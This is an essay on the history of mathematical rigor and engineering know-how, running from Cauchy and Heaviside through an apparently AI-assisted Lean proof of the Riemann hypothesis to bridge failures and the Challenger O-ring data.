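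In the 1820s Augustin-Louis Cauchy rebuilt calculus on the idea of a limit, which Karl Weierstrass later defined precisely. In their version the increase in x is an ordinary nonzero number, h, and the growth per unit is 2x + h. Saying that the growth rate is 2x means only that, for any positive margin ε, however small, 2x + h is within ε of 2x whenever h is smaller than ε in size. This definition uses no infinitesimals and never sets h to zero, so Berkeley's objection no longer applies.

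Around 1960 the logician Abraham Robinson brought infinitesimals back by using modern logic to construct a larger number system that contains both them and the ordinary numbers. It obeys the same rules of algebra. In this system, known as nonstandard analysis, dx is not zero, so dividing by it is allowed. Step 3 becomes a separate operation, which replaces 2x + dx with 2x, the one ordinary number infinitely close to it.

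The same answer therefore has two justifications, only one of which depends on infinitesimals. Both can also be used to identify cases where the method fails. For example, the function |x|, which makes negative numbers positive, grows at a rate of 1 to the right of zero and −1 to the left, so it has no growth rate at zero itself. Leibniz's steps were close to Robinson's, but Leibniz could not have given Robinson's reasons because the logic they depend on did not yet exist.

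### Heaviside's operators

In the 1880s and 1890s Oliver Heaviside, a self-taught English electrical engineer, solved the equations of telegraph cables by writing differentiation, the operation of taking a rate of change, as p and treating it as if it were a number.

Suppose that y′ + y = 1 and that y = 0 at time zero, where y′ is the rate of change of y. In suitable units, this describes the charge on a capacitor after someone connects it to a battery through a resistor. Heaviside would solve it like this:

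1. Write y′ as py, so that (p + 1)y = 1.
2. Divide, as if p were a number: y = 1/(1 + p).
3. Expand this by ordinary algebra: y = 1/p − 1/p² + 1/p³ − …
4. Since p means differentiation, let 1/p mean the reverse, integration from time zero. Integrating the number 1 once gives t, twice gives t²/2, and three times gives t³/6.
5. Therefore y = t − t²/2 + t³/6 − …, which is the series for 1 − e^(−t).

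The answer is correct. Its rate of change is e^(−t), and adding that to the answer gives 1, as the equation requires. At time zero, the answer equals 0.

The same algebra can also give a wrong answer. Another valid expansion of 1/(1 + p) for numbers is 1 − p + p² − …. Since the rate of change of a constant is zero, this gives y = 1, which satisfies the equation but not the starting condition. Heaviside, who considered mathematics an experimental science, relied on experience and on testing his results to decide which manipulations to trust.

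The Royal Society published two parts of Heaviside's long paper on operators in 1893. It rejected the third part the next year after its referee, the mathematician William Burnside, objected to the lack of rigor. Heaviside later defended his methods by asking whether he should refuse dinner because he did not fully understand digestion.

In 1916 Thomas Bromwich showed how to get Heaviside's results from a well-understood kind of integral. Engineers now usually use a related method, the Laplace transform, which turns y into a new function Y(p) and turns its rate of change into

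pY(p) − y(0)

This formula explains why Heaviside's trick works and when it doesn't. Replacing differentiation with multiplication by p gives the right answer if y starts at zero. Otherwise, the answer needs a correction for the starting value.

Dirac's delta function needed a more drastic repair. When someone switches on a battery, the voltage jumps from 0 to 1, so its rate of change is zero except at that instant, when it is infinite. Dirac used such spikes in quantum mechanics and assumed that each had an area of 1. No function behaves this way, because a single point has no width and so contributes no area. In the 1940s Laurent Schwartz redefined the delta as a rule that takes any smooth function f and returns f(0), which was all that physicists had needed it to do. He called such rules distributions. Every distribution has a derivative, but there is no general way to multiply two distributions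 together. Some of the infinities that renormalization removes come from attempts to do so.

### False theorems

Cauchy did more than almost anyone to make calculus rigorous, but the 1821 textbook in which he began to do so contains a famous mistake. He offered a proof that if you add up infinitely many continuous functions and the sum converges, the sum is also continuous, meaning that its graph has no jumps. In 1826 the Norwegian mathematician Niels Henrik Abel gave a counterexample:

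sin x − (sin 2x)/2 + (sin 3x)/3 − …

Every term is a smooth wave. Between −π and π the sum is x/2, so at x = 3.1 it is 1.55. At x = π every term is zero, so the sum is zero, and at x = 3.2 it is about −1.54. Joseph Fourier had been using series like this for years to study heat flow, so the evidence against the theorem existed before Cauchy published it.

Cauchy's theorem fails here because the closer x is to π, the more terms one must add to get near the final sum. George Stokes and Philipp Seidel identified this behavior in the late 1840s, and the corrected theorem rules it out by requiring that the same number of terms be enough for every x. Some historians think Cauchy had a stronger condition in mind and stated a true theorem badly, but either way, his readers could not tell from his statement when it would fail.

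The Italian school of algebraic geometry went wrong on a larger scale. From about 1885 to 1935, a group centered on Rome and led by Guido Castelnuovo, Federigo Enriques and Francesco Severi studied surfaces defined by polynomial equations. Their intuition about these surfaces was superb, and later mathematicians used modern methods to prove their greatest achievement, a classification of algebraic surfaces, again. But their own proofs relied on intuition about what a typical surface looks like, and became even less rigorous under Severi's leadership.

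In 1946 Severi published what he believed was a proof that a surface of degree six has at most 52 nodes, points where the surface looks like two cones meeting at their tips. Fifty years later Wolf Barth constructed one with 65. By then Oscar Zariski, André Weil and others had rebuilt algebraic geometry on algebraic foundations, partly because outsiders could no longer tell which of the Italian geometers' results to believe.

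### Which answers could people check?

The methods that succeeded were not obviously more rigorous than the ones that failed. Heaviside's algebra looks much less rigorous than Cauchy's failed proof. But anyone could check a particular answer of Heaviside's without relying on his method, by putting it back into the equation or measuring the current in a cable.

Cauchy and Severi made claims about infinitely many cases. To refute Severi, somebody had to construct a surface with more than 52 nodes, which was very hard. Meanwhile, the readers who judged the Italian proofs had often learned the same intuitions as the people who wrote them, so their agreement was weak evidence.

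A claim about all numbers can be false even after a huge number of successful checks. A standard formula, li(x), estimates the number of primes up to x. For a million it gives about 78,628, while the true number is 78,498. Mathematicians have confirmed that the estimate is too high for every x from 2 up to 10¹⁹. Yet in 1914 J. E. Littlewood proved that it is sometimes too low, and the lowest known place where this happens is near 10³¹⁶.

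Independent checks can also vindicate a method that seems as if it shouldn't work. In 1991 Philip Candelas and three other physicists used string theory to count certain curves in a geometric space, and got 317,206,375. Two mathematicians, Geir Ellingsrud and Stein Arild Strømme, had used more conventional methods and got 2,682,549,425. They then found an error in their computer program, and the corrected count agreed with the physicists'.

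### Jaffe and Quinn against Thurston

In *Theoretical mathematics* (1993), the mathematical physicist Arthur Jaffe and the topologist Frank Quinn considered whether mathematicians should accept such results without proof. They observed that theoretical physicists can omit proofs because experiments will show whether they are right. Jaffe and Quinn thought mathematicians, who have no such experiments, must rely on rigorous proof to check their results.

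Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn accepted speculation but objected when people announced a theorem, only sketched the argument and took the credit, because this left others with little reason to do the hard work of completing the proof. They wanted authors to label incomplete work clearly and a major share of the credit to go to whoever supplied the proof. Their cautionary examples included the Italian school and William Thurston's geometrization theorem, which describes how to cut three-dimensional spaces into pieces with standard shapes. They said Thurston had given "beautiful but insufficient hints" for the theorem.

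Thurston replied in *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994) that placing mathematicians on a scale from speculation to rigor left out most of what they do. He measured success by whether their work helped people "understand and think more clearly and effectively about math". He recalled proving one theorem after another early in his career about foliations, which are ways of filling a space with thin layers. He wrote up the proofs in the usual way, and other mathematicians abandoned the field. He believed his papers had given them results without the way of thinking behind them. With geometrization he put much more effort into teaching people the ideas, and the field grew.

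This is one man's memory of two fields, and Thurston was answering criticism of his own work. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) says people often forget that context when they quote him. But his theorem held up, unlike Severi's. Other mathematicians published full proofs of what he had claimed, and in 2002 and 2003 Grigori Perelman proved the more general conjecture.

The journal also invited other critics. In *Responses to "Theoretical Mathematics"*, Michael Atiyah warned that Jaffe and Quinn's standards would condemn mathematics to "an arthritic old age", while Saunders Mac Lane defended proof as its foundation. Another contributor objected that "theoretical mathematics" already existed under the name of applied mathematics. Jaffe and Quinn answered in *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"* that most of the reaction they had received from mathematicians was favorable, and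 that the editor had sought out people who disagreed. They added that they did not object to physicists doing physics, only to work that was meant to count as mathematics.

Jaffe and Quinn seem to have been right about the Italian school, where trust in a few leaders' intuition let false theorems stand. But rigor would not have solved the problem Thurston described, since his theorems about foliations were correct and proved, and a proof can show that a theorem is true without explaining much about why.

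### The four-color theorem

Thurston's own example was the four-color theorem, which says that four colors are enough for any flat map if neighboring countries must differ. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that mathematicians accepted for eleven years, until Percy Heawood found a mistake in it. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the theorem with a computer. Their argument runs as follows:

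1. Suppose that some maps need a fifth color, and take one with the fewest countries.
2. Any such map must contain at least one of nearly 2,000 particular arrangements of countries.
3. For each arrangement, the computer confirms that if four colors are enough for certain smaller maps, they are enough for this one too.
4. Four colors are enough for every smaller map, because this one was the smallest exception. So it is not an exception after all.

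The logic is simple, but step 3 took more than a thousand hours of computing, and nobody could check it by hand. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that a mathematical theorem now rested partly on an experiment. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) similarly describes how mathematicians moved their standards of proof closer to those of the natural sciences as they adapted to earlier technology. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a version in which a computer also checked every step of the logic. Thurston thought the controversy had little to do with doubts about the theorem, and that people wanted to understand the proof as well as know the result.

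A formula of Heawood's shows what they were missing. For a surface with h holes, such as a doughnut with h = 1, he proved that the number of colors needed is at most

(7 + √(1 + 48h))/2, rounded down

Heawood's formula correctly gives seven colours for a doughnut. It also gives the right number, four, for a surface with no holes (h = 0), but Heawood's proof does not work in that case. The long list of cases in the computer proof of the four-colour theorem doesn't show whether this agreement is a coincidence. It could be, because the corresponding formula for one-sided surfaces gives seven for the Klein bottle, where six are enough.

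### The Riemann hypothesis

The gap between proof and understanding is now much wider. The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the points where a certain function equals zero. It implies that, for x of at least 2,657, the number of primes up to x differs from li(x) by less than √x × ln(x)/(8π). At x = 1,000,000, this allows a difference of about 550, and the actual difference is about 130.

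On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Such checking is possible partly because of an earlier failure in mathematics. In 1901 Bertrand Russell showed that naive set theory contradicts itself by considering the set of all sets that do not contain themselves, which contains itself if and only if it doesn't. The crisis that followed lasted about thirty years, and Tao notes that it left mathematicians with explicit rules of reasoning that a machine can apply.

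The day after Alpöge's release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof is correct. They had made four checks:

1. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which is part of Lean's standard mathematical library.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same proof.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves that statement and not some other one.
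4. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof. Two of them come with their own formal proofs that they cannot accept a false one.

Williams (2026) explains in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof could be wrong only if all these checkers had unnoticed bugs at once. Claude is a neural network whose workings nobody can fully explain, but mathematicians did not have to trust it. Lean's core checker is an ordinary program that an expert can read, and it tests each step regardless of where it came from. This check is much stronger than Heaviside's because it covers the whole argument, not just particular answers.

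It explains very little, however. "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true," said Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist and leading advocate of Lean, quoted in *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026). Alpöge acknowledged that he had released the argument before mastering much of the mathematics around it. He mentioned an unreadable written version of more than 250,000 pages, but later admitted that the number was a joke. The real figure was about 60,000, according to *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026).

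The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, object to calling this a proof in the traditional sense. They argue that a proof should contain ideas that mathematicians can grasp and share, and give readers reasons to believe the theorem without taking anyone's word for it. They have a point about what mathematicians have lost, but "empty" goes too far. Yates (2026) points out in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that mathematicians had proved hundreds of results of the form "If the Riemann hypothesis is true, then …". All their conclusions now hold, whether or not anyone understands the proof.

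New mathematics is harder to get out of a proof that nobody can follow. Williams reports that mathematicians hope to find ideas in the proof that they can use elsewhere, but that it is too long and rough for them to tell yet whether it contains any. Its style may also make this harder, since *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) cites findings that AI-generated proofs tend to be wordy, dwell on local details and favor procedure over structural insight. Tao warned in August that a verified proof of a major result might soon arrive without anyone able to explain it. He thinks many applications become feasible only after people have fully digested a theory, and he considers the last stage, when a result gets "its right proof rather than its first proof", the most valuable.

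Mathematicians have managed the earlier stages of this with at least one AI proof. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported in October that human experts had unpacked a proof of a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge expects that people will greatly simplify the new argument too. On December 1, hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theater to hear the number theorist Jack Thorne talk about it (Plus Maths, *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*).

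## Is know-how without an explanation a kind of knowledge?

The computer-checked proof of the four color theorem assured mathematicians that the theorem was true without showing them clearly why. Cornish engineers and nineteenth-century anesthetists could not explain their results either, but they mainly had know-how rather than a proven fact. Philosophers have argued since the 1940s over whether know-how is a separate kind of knowledge or a form of factual knowledge. The answer affects how far to trust a technique that nobody can explain, because people can write a fact down and ask whether it still holds in a new situation, but they can judge an ability only by how it has performed so far.

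### Ryle's regress

Gilbert Ryle, an Oxford philosopher, held that knowing how to do something is not a matter of knowing facts. He called the opposite view the "intellectualist legend". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* quotes his best-known argument against it, from *The Concept of Mind* (1949), which goes roughly like this:

1. Suppose that to do anything intelligently, a person must first consider some relevant fact.
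2. Considering a fact is itself something people do well or badly. A chess player can think of the wrong maxim at the wrong moment.
3. So the person must first consider another fact in order to consider the first one intelligently, and so on. Nobody could ever begin.

Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson, who revived the debate with *Knowing How* (2001), denied that people must deliberately consider a fact before using it. That seems right, since a driver who brakes at a red light uses the knowledge that the light is red without first deciding to think about it. They held that knowing how to swim is like knowing when the train leaves, which means knowing a fact that answers the question. For swimming, the fact is that a particular way of moving is a way to swim.

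Someone can know such a fact and still be unable to swim. Suppose an instructor points at a swimmer and truthfully tells a beginner, "That is a way in which you could swim too." The beginner may believe it and still sink. Stanley and Williamson would say that the beginner doesn't know this fact under a "practical mode of presentation", as a swimmer does. Critics find the phrase obscure, and some suspect that it merely renames know-how. Carlotta Pavese has tried to make it precise by comparing it to a computer program, which breaks a task into steps so small that the machine can already carry out each one. This is clearer, but it seems to concede much of what Ryle wanted, because the smallest steps are then things a person can simply do. Ryle's view that know-how is an ability also has a problem, because a ski instructor may know how to do a stunt, and teach it well, without being able to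 do it herself.

The two sides differ less over unexplained techniques than they appear to, because both accept that a person can know something about how to do a task without being able to explain why the method works. If Stanley and Williamson are right, a Cornish engineer knew the fact that a particular method was a way to build an efficient engine. He could know this without knowing why it worked or which changes would ruin the engine. If Ryle is right, the engineer had an ability. Ryle distinguished skill from mere habit by the way a skilled person notices mistakes and adjusts, so the engineer could adapt his design to a new mine, but only as far as practice had prepared him.

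### Polanyi's cyclist and Bunge's magnet

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell." One of his examples was riding a bicycle. A rider who starts to tip over steers toward that side, and the resulting curve pushes him upright. For a given tilt, the curve has to be four times gentler at twice the speed. Hardly any cyclists know this rule, and nobody learns to ride by studying it.

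There is decent evidence that such knowledge matters outside sport. In 1974, the sociologist Harry Collins reported on British laboratories trying to copy a new kind of gas laser. None got one to work from written sources alone, and the ones that succeeded had been in contact with people who had already built one. Someone might still have been able to write the missing knowledge down. The economic historian Mokyr points out in *Long-term Economic growth and the History of Technology* that people sometimes leave instructions unwritten because writing them down isn't worth it.

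Being unable to say how one does something is also different from being unable to say why it works. Physicists can explain how the cyclist balances, even though the cyclist cannot describe it. By contrast, any doctor could state the dose of aspirin long before anyone knew how it relieved pain.

Mario Bunge, an Argentine physicist and philosopher, wrote about this second kind of ignorance. In *Technology as Applied Science* (1966) he distinguished rules that merely work from "grounded" rules, whose success follows from a known law. For example, the rule that heating a magnetic metal demagnetizes it is grounded in the law that every such metal loses its magnetism above a certain temperature, about 770 °C for iron and 1,100 °C for cobalt. A smith who had only worked with iron might have a reliable rule about heating it to 800 °C, but the rule would fail for cobalt and the smith wouldn't know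 why.

Bunge was too strict in thinking that people should find out why a rule works before they adopt it. By this standard, nobody should have used ether in 1846, and parents in the 1980s should have kept giving aspirin to children with flu until somebody found the cause of Reye's syndrome. His distinction is still useful, but it often applies to parts of a technique instead of the whole.

### Forty-eight propellers

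Walter Vincenti, an aeronautical engineer turned historian, gives a good example of a partly grounded technique in *What Engineers Know and How They Know It* (1990). He examines the propeller tests that William Durand and Everett Lesley ran at Stanford University from 1916 to 1926.

A propeller has to suit both the engine and the airplane, and designers at the time could not accurately predict from theory how a given shape would perform. George de Bothezat promised "an exact quantitative analysis" in *The General Theory of Blade Screws*, but Watts (1920) warned readers of his design manual that anyone hoping for a strictly mathematical theory would be disappointed. Designers still needed performance figures, so Durand and Lesley set out to measure them.

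Durand's *Experimental Research on Air Propellers* (1917) describes the first round of tests. He and Lesley had 48 model propellers carved out of pine, each three feet across. The models covered every combination of five features: three pitches (the distance a propeller would move forward in one turn if it cut through the air like a screw through wood), two ways of distributing the pitch along the blade, two blade widths, two outlines and two cross-sections. Every model could therefore be compared with others that differed from it in only one feature, so a designer could see what wider blades did when nothing else changed. Vincenti calls this method parameter variation and traces it to Smeaton, who had tested model water wheels this way before he surveyed the Newcastle engines.

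The experimenters mounted each model in a wind tunnel, usually in a wind of about 30 or 40 miles per hour, and ran it at a series of speeds. They measured its thrust and the twisting force needed to turn it. They also checked that the tunnel wasn't distorting the results, by testing with a narrower stream of air. Narrowing the stream from 5.5 feet to 4 feet raised the thrust by 6 or 7 percent, but narrowing it to 5 made little difference, so the full width was evidently enough.

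### The theory that the tests assumed

A table of results for three-foot models is of no use to someone who is building an eight-foot propeller, unless there is a way to get from one to the other. For this Durand relied on dimensional analysis, which starts from the principle that both sides of a physical equation must have the same units. Suppose that, for a given shape, thrust depends only on the density of the air, the airspeed V, the propeller's diameter D and its number of turns per second N. The units then allow an equation of only one form:

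thrust = density × D² × V² × f(V/ND)

V/ND is the distance the airplane moves during one turn of the propeller, measured in propeller diameters. Durand and Lesley measured f, which depends on the propeller's shape, because the reasoning about units cannot determine it. But that reasoning does imply that V/ND is the only ratio that matters, so they did not have to vary speed, diameter and rate of turning separately.

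Durand worked through the example of an eight-foot propeller turning 20 times a second on an airplane flying at 72 miles per hour, or 105.6 feet per second, at an altitude of 3,000 feet. V/ND is 105.6/(20 × 8), or 0.66. A three-foot model in a 40-mile-per-hour wind has the same ratio when it turns about 30 times a second, and a model of the first of the 48 shapes would then pull with a force of about 16 pounds. Durand multiplied this by (8/3)² for the size, by (72/40)² for the speed and by about 0.93 for the thinner air. The full-size propeller would therefore pull with a force of 347 pounds, at an efficiency of 74 percent.

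Durand acknowledged that the equation leaves things out. He listed some fifteen things that could affect a propeller, including the air's viscosity (its resistance to flowing), the speed of sound in it and the elasticity of the blades. To match the effects of viscosity as well, the model in his example would need a wind of 192 miles per hour and more than 8,500 turns a minute. Its tips would then move faster than sound, while those of the real propeller moved at less than half that speed. No small model can match a full-size propeller in every respect. Durand expected the neglected effects to be small, but he wrote that the final justification for his method "must be sought in actual experience rather than in abstract reasoning".

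In the laboratory, propellers of the same shape with diameters from 30 to 48 inches gave nearly the same curve. In 1924, Lesley took five full-size propellers to Langley Field in Virginia for a harder test, in flight on a naval airplane. *Comparison of Tests on Air Propellers in Flight with Wind Tunnel Model* (Durand and Lesley, 1926) describes how thrust was measured in the air. The pilot first glided with the propeller turning just fast enough to produce almost no thrust, so that the slope of the glide gave the airplane's drag. In powered flight, the thrust had to equal that drag plus any force needed to climb.

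The propellers' efficiencies were close to those of the models, but they produced 6 to 10 percent more thrust and absorbed 6 to 10 percent more power than predicted from the models. A designer could therefore use the tables to pick an efficient propeller, but would have to allow for the engine turning it a little more slowly than expected. Some of the difference in power may come from the engine, whose output fell by about 3.5 percent between calibrations.

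In Bunge's terms, the step from model to full size was mostly grounded, while the numbers themselves were not. Vincenti argues that designers could use such numbers without waiting for a good theory of the airflow. In *The Experimental Assessment of Engineering Theory as a Tool for Design* (2001), he describes how research engineers use experiments to find out how well a theory will work in design, which need not involve testing whether it is true in every detail. This is a persuasive defense of engineering knowledge, but the propeller tests were not a success for trial and error alone. Without the theory of similarity, Durand and Lesley would have had accurate data about 48 models but little basis for applying it to full-size propellers.

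### Do unexplained techniques stop improving?

Mokyr accepts that people can invent a technique without knowing why it works, but he argues that they will then find it hard to improve. In *Knowledge, Technology, and Economic Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (1999), he calls what people know about the natural phenomena behind a technique its "epistemic base". In the extreme case, which he calls a singleton technique, they know only that it works. Someone who knows more can guess which changes are likely to help, avoid hopeless ones and adapt the technique to new purposes. Mokyr thinks inventors without that knowledge soon run into diminishing returns.

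Smallpox vaccination fits this argument well. Edward Jenner showed in 1796 that infecting people with cowpox, a mild disease, protected them from smallpox. It was one of the most valuable medical discoveries, but for more than eighty years it led to no other vaccines, because nobody knew what made cowpox work and so nobody could look for the same thing in other diseases. Louis Pasteur made the next vaccines around 1880 by weakening particular microbes. Jenner also believed that one vaccination protected a person for life. Vaccinated people later caught smallpox, which showed doctors that the protection wears off.

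The Dutch East India Company had citrus trees at the Cape of Good Hope in the mid-seventeenth century, but seafarers kept losing and rediscovering fresh fruit as a remedy for scurvy. Mokyr notes that for a century and a half after James Lind's treatise on the disease, people learned nothing further about why fruit worked. A technique without an explanation may be hard to preserve and to improve, since nobody can say which part of it is essential.

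Painkillers don't fit Mokyr's argument well. It implies that aspirin should have had no good successors until Vane discovered how it worked in 1971, but chemists at the British company Boots made ibuprofen in 1961, and patients were taking it by 1969. The chemists found it by testing hundreds of compounds for their ability to reduce redness on guinea pigs' skin. Boots had to withdraw an earlier drug from the same program, ibufenac, because it damaged some patients' livers. Still, trial and error produced a drug that hundreds of millions of people now use. The Cornish engine is a mixed case, because it improved for 35 years without thermodynamics, but then the improvement slowed.

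Mokyr could reply that his definition of the epistemic base includes measurements and catalogs. He describes much of early aeronautics as an attempt to tabulate lift and drag for each wing shape at each angle. By that definition, Boots, Durand and the Cornish engineers all had a fairly wide base. But then he is arguing about knowledge in general, and no longer showing that people must know why a technique works before they can improve it.

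A better predictor may be how dangerous a trial is. Boots could test a compound on a guinea pig, and Durand and Lesley could test a bad propeller without endangering a pilot. A doctor in 1820 who wanted a vaccine against scarlet fever would have had little idea what material to try, and could have found out only by risking people's lives. An explanation is most valuable when trials are this dangerous, because it reduces the number needed.

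### Inside and outside the tested range

Within the tested range, know-how gives people most of what they need, including the ability to fix faults. Before the 1924 flights, Lesley's team noticed that the engine ran roughly and turned the propellers more slowly than they expected from the model tests. Switching fuels didn't help. They then fixed a small leak in the intake manifold, replaced the magnetos that supplied the sparks and wired the mixture control in place, and the engine stopped misfiring. They needed to know how an engine normally runs and what usually goes wrong with it, but they didn't need a theory of combustion.

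Know-how gives people much less reason to expect success in conditions they have not tried. In 1928, government engineers at Langley developed a metal cowling, or cover, for air-cooled engines that raised the speed of a Curtiss Hawk from 118 to 137 miles per hour. *Engineering Science and the Development of the NACA Low-Drag Engine Cowling* explains that the cowling depended heavily on the shape of the airplane behind it and would have done much less for a Bellanca or a Stinson. The press treated it as an invention that would improve any airplane, but aircraft builders understood that they had to fit a cowling to each design and test it again. They could use the same method to develop cowlings for other airplanes, but a builder who just copied the Hawk's would have been extrapolating.

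Explanations have limits too, so the difference between having one and lacking one is partly a matter of degree. Carnot's theory could not predict when a boiler seam would fail, and Mokyr observes that widening the epistemic base eventually brings diminishing returns. He also points out that a false explanation can support a technique that works. People drained swamps to get rid of the "bad air" they thought caused malaria, and this reduced the disease because it deprived mosquitoes of places to breed. But the same theory gave them no reason to cover a water barrel, where mosquitoes also breed. A false explanation can even be worse than none, as when Woolf trusted his mistaken rule about steam and went looking for a leak in the pistons.

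A good explanation, even an incomplete one, adds some idea of what it leaves out. Durand's list of neglected influences included the speed of sound. During the 1920s, engineers found that propellers lose efficiency as their tips approach that speed. A designer could not have learned this from the tables, because the tips of the 48 models never moved fast enough. Someone who had read the list would have known that fast tips might cause trouble, but not how much efficiency the propeller would lose.

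## What goes wrong when a rule is used beyond the range where it was tested?

Engineers routinely extrapolate, as when they build a bridge longer than any before it. This usually works, and each success makes the next step look safer than it may be. Four famous disasters followed runs of such successes. At the River Dee and at Quebec, engineers extended rules of thumb to larger structures. At Tacoma Narrows they had a sound theory, but it left out a force that had not mattered before. Before the last flight of the space shuttle *Challenger*, managers looked at only part of the record of earlier flights.

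### The Dee Bridge, 1847

Cast iron resists squeezing well but pulling badly, and founders in the 1840s could not cast it in pieces much longer than 30 feet. To cross wider gaps, railway engineers bolted several castings end to end and strengthened them with bars of wrought iron, which resists pulling better. Robert Stephenson, one of Britain's leading engineers, used this design for a railway bridge over the Dee at Chester. Its three 98-foot spans were almost ten feet longer than the longest in earlier bridges of the type.

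Lengthening the girder by a tenth, from 89 feet to 98, increases the bending stress by about 21 percent if the cross-section and the load on each foot stay the same, because the stress grows with the square of the span. Velez (2013), in *Design Complacency*, explains that Stephenson took his strength formula from tests on much shorter girders. The castings alone would bear only about one and a half times the expected load. He counted on the wrought-iron bars to raise this margin, but he could not calculate by how much.

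The government's inspector disliked the design but passed the bridge in 1846, and he more or less admitted that he did so because so many similar bridges seemed to be standing up well. On May 24, 1847, six trains crossed safely. Stephenson then had workers spread five inches of crushed stone, weighing about 18 tons, over the timbers to protect them from hot cinders. The next train broke a girder and fell into the river, and five people died.

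The official investigators found that the wrought-iron bars went slack when the girders bent, so the bars gave little help. Brady, in *The 30 year failure cycle*, attributes the collapse to buckling, in which the girder twisted and bowed sideways, and notes that the bars made this worse by squeezing the iron they were meant to relieve. The track rested on a ledge along one side of each girder, which twisted the girder further. The foundry had tested the girders with balanced loads. Other engineers blame a crack that grew from the sharp corner of a decorative molding each time a train passed. Several of these causes may have acted together, and Stephenson's formula covered none of them.

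### The Quebec Bridge, 1907

The Forth Bridge in Scotland, finished in 1890, made the cantilever popular for heavy railway bridges. In this design, arms extend from piers on each side and hold up the middle of the span. Engineers began building a bridge over the St. Lawrence near Quebec with a planned main span of 1,800 feet, almost 100 feet longer than the Forth's and the longest in the world.

The lower edges of the arms were huge steel columns under compression. A column that is too slender for its load bows sideways and collapses long before the steel itself is crushed. Each Quebec column was made of several tall plates, and a lattice of small bars was supposed to hold them together so that they acted as one piece. Engineers had fitted their formulas for column strength to tests on much smaller columns, and they sized the lattice mostly by custom.

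Theodore Cooper, the consulting engineer, had also lengthened the span from an earlier plan of 1,600 feet, and the designers kept using a weight estimate that was too low. If engineers enlarge every part of a bridge in the same proportion, its weight grows with the cube of its length, but the cross-sectional areas of its parts grow only with the square. The stress from the bridge's own weight therefore grows in proportion to its length. When Cooper learned of the error, much of the steel was already in place, and he judged the extra stress acceptable.

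In August 1907 workers noticed that some of the columns were bending. Cooper, who never visited the site during construction, telegraphed from New York that no more load should go on the bridge, but his warning did not reach the site in time. The bridge fell on August 29, killing 75 of the 86 workers on it. A royal commission blamed the weak lattice and the judgment of Cooper and the design engineer, Peter Szlapka. It also concluded that nobody in the profession knew enough about large steel columns to design such a bridge economically.

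### The Tacoma Narrows Bridge, 1940

Leon Moisseiff, who designed the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State, had a better tool than Stephenson or Cooper. Deflection theory was the standard method for calculating how a suspension bridge bends under traffic. Older calculations had assumed that the cables kept their shape. Deflection theory takes into account that a heavy cable resists being pulled out of shape, which helps to stiffen the deck. Leaving out a correction for the stretching of the cable, the resistance to a pattern of load that repeats over a length L has two parts:

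resistance = a × (deck stiffness)/L⁴ + b × (cable tension)/L²

Here a and b are fixed positive numbers. As L grows, the deck's contribution shrinks much faster than the cable's. On a very long bridge, traffic will therefore hardly bend even a quite flexible deck. This reasoning is correct, and engineers used it to build the George Washington Bridge in New York, which opened in 1931 and is still in use.

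Moisseiff took the idea further at Tacoma. Brady reports that the main span was 72 times as long as the bridge was wide, more than double the ratio for the George Washington Bridge. The deck weighed less than 6,000 pounds per foot, compared with 31,000 for the George Washington Bridge. The bridge at Tacoma opened in July 1940 and soon became known for its rolling motion. On November 7, in a 42-mile-per-hour wind, the deck began to twist violently and then fell into the water, killing only a dog in an abandoned car.

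A steady wind of that strength could not have broken the bridge, which Moisseiff had designed for much greater sideways pressure. But the equation above leaves out the deck's motion. When a light, flexible deck twists, it changes the flow of air around it, and the air can then push it further in the same direction. If the wind adds more energy in each cycle than friction removes, the motion grows until something breaks. On heavier, stiffer bridges this effect had been too small to matter.

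The investigators found that Moisseiff had followed the accepted practice of his day, but he had some warning. Wind had wrecked several suspension bridges in the nineteenth century, and some newer ones, including the Thousand Islands Bridge, had moved alarmingly. The engineer Henry Petroski wrote in American Scientist (2004) that designers tried to steady such bridges with extra cables but could not agree on where the cables should go.

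### *Challenger*, 1986

Two solid-fuel boosters, each assembled from segments, helped the space shuttle take off. At every joint between segments, a pair of rubber O-rings kept the hot gas in. Ignition opened the joints slightly, and the rings had to spring out fast enough to fill the gap, but rubber springs back more slowly when it is cold. On January 28, 1986, gas leaked through a joint in *Challenger*'s right booster, and the shuttle broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard.

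Several earlier shuttles had come back with scorched or eroded O-rings, although the designers had not expected any damage to them. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* found that managers at NASA and at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, came to accept such damage as long as it stayed within what earlier flights had survived. This empirical rule had been tested only at joint temperatures from 53°F to 81°F, and the forecast for the Challenger launch was 31°F.

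Investigators had examined O-rings from 23 earlier flights. Seven had damage in the joints that later failed on *Challenger*, at temperatures of 53, 57, 58, 63, 70, 70 and 75 degrees. The launches at 53 and 75 degrees each damaged two of the six main rings, and the other five launches damaged one each. On a chart of these seven flights, the points form a shallow U, and the cold seems no worse than the warmth. Adding the 16 flights without damage changes the picture:

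| Temperature at the joint | Flights | Flights with damage |
|---|---|---|
| 53–63°F | 4 | 4 |
| 66–69°F | 6 | 0 |
| 70–73°F | 6 | 2 |
| 75–81°F | 7 | 1 |

If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would be 35/8,855, or about 1 in 250. This figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because one chooses to test the four coldest flights only after seeing the table.

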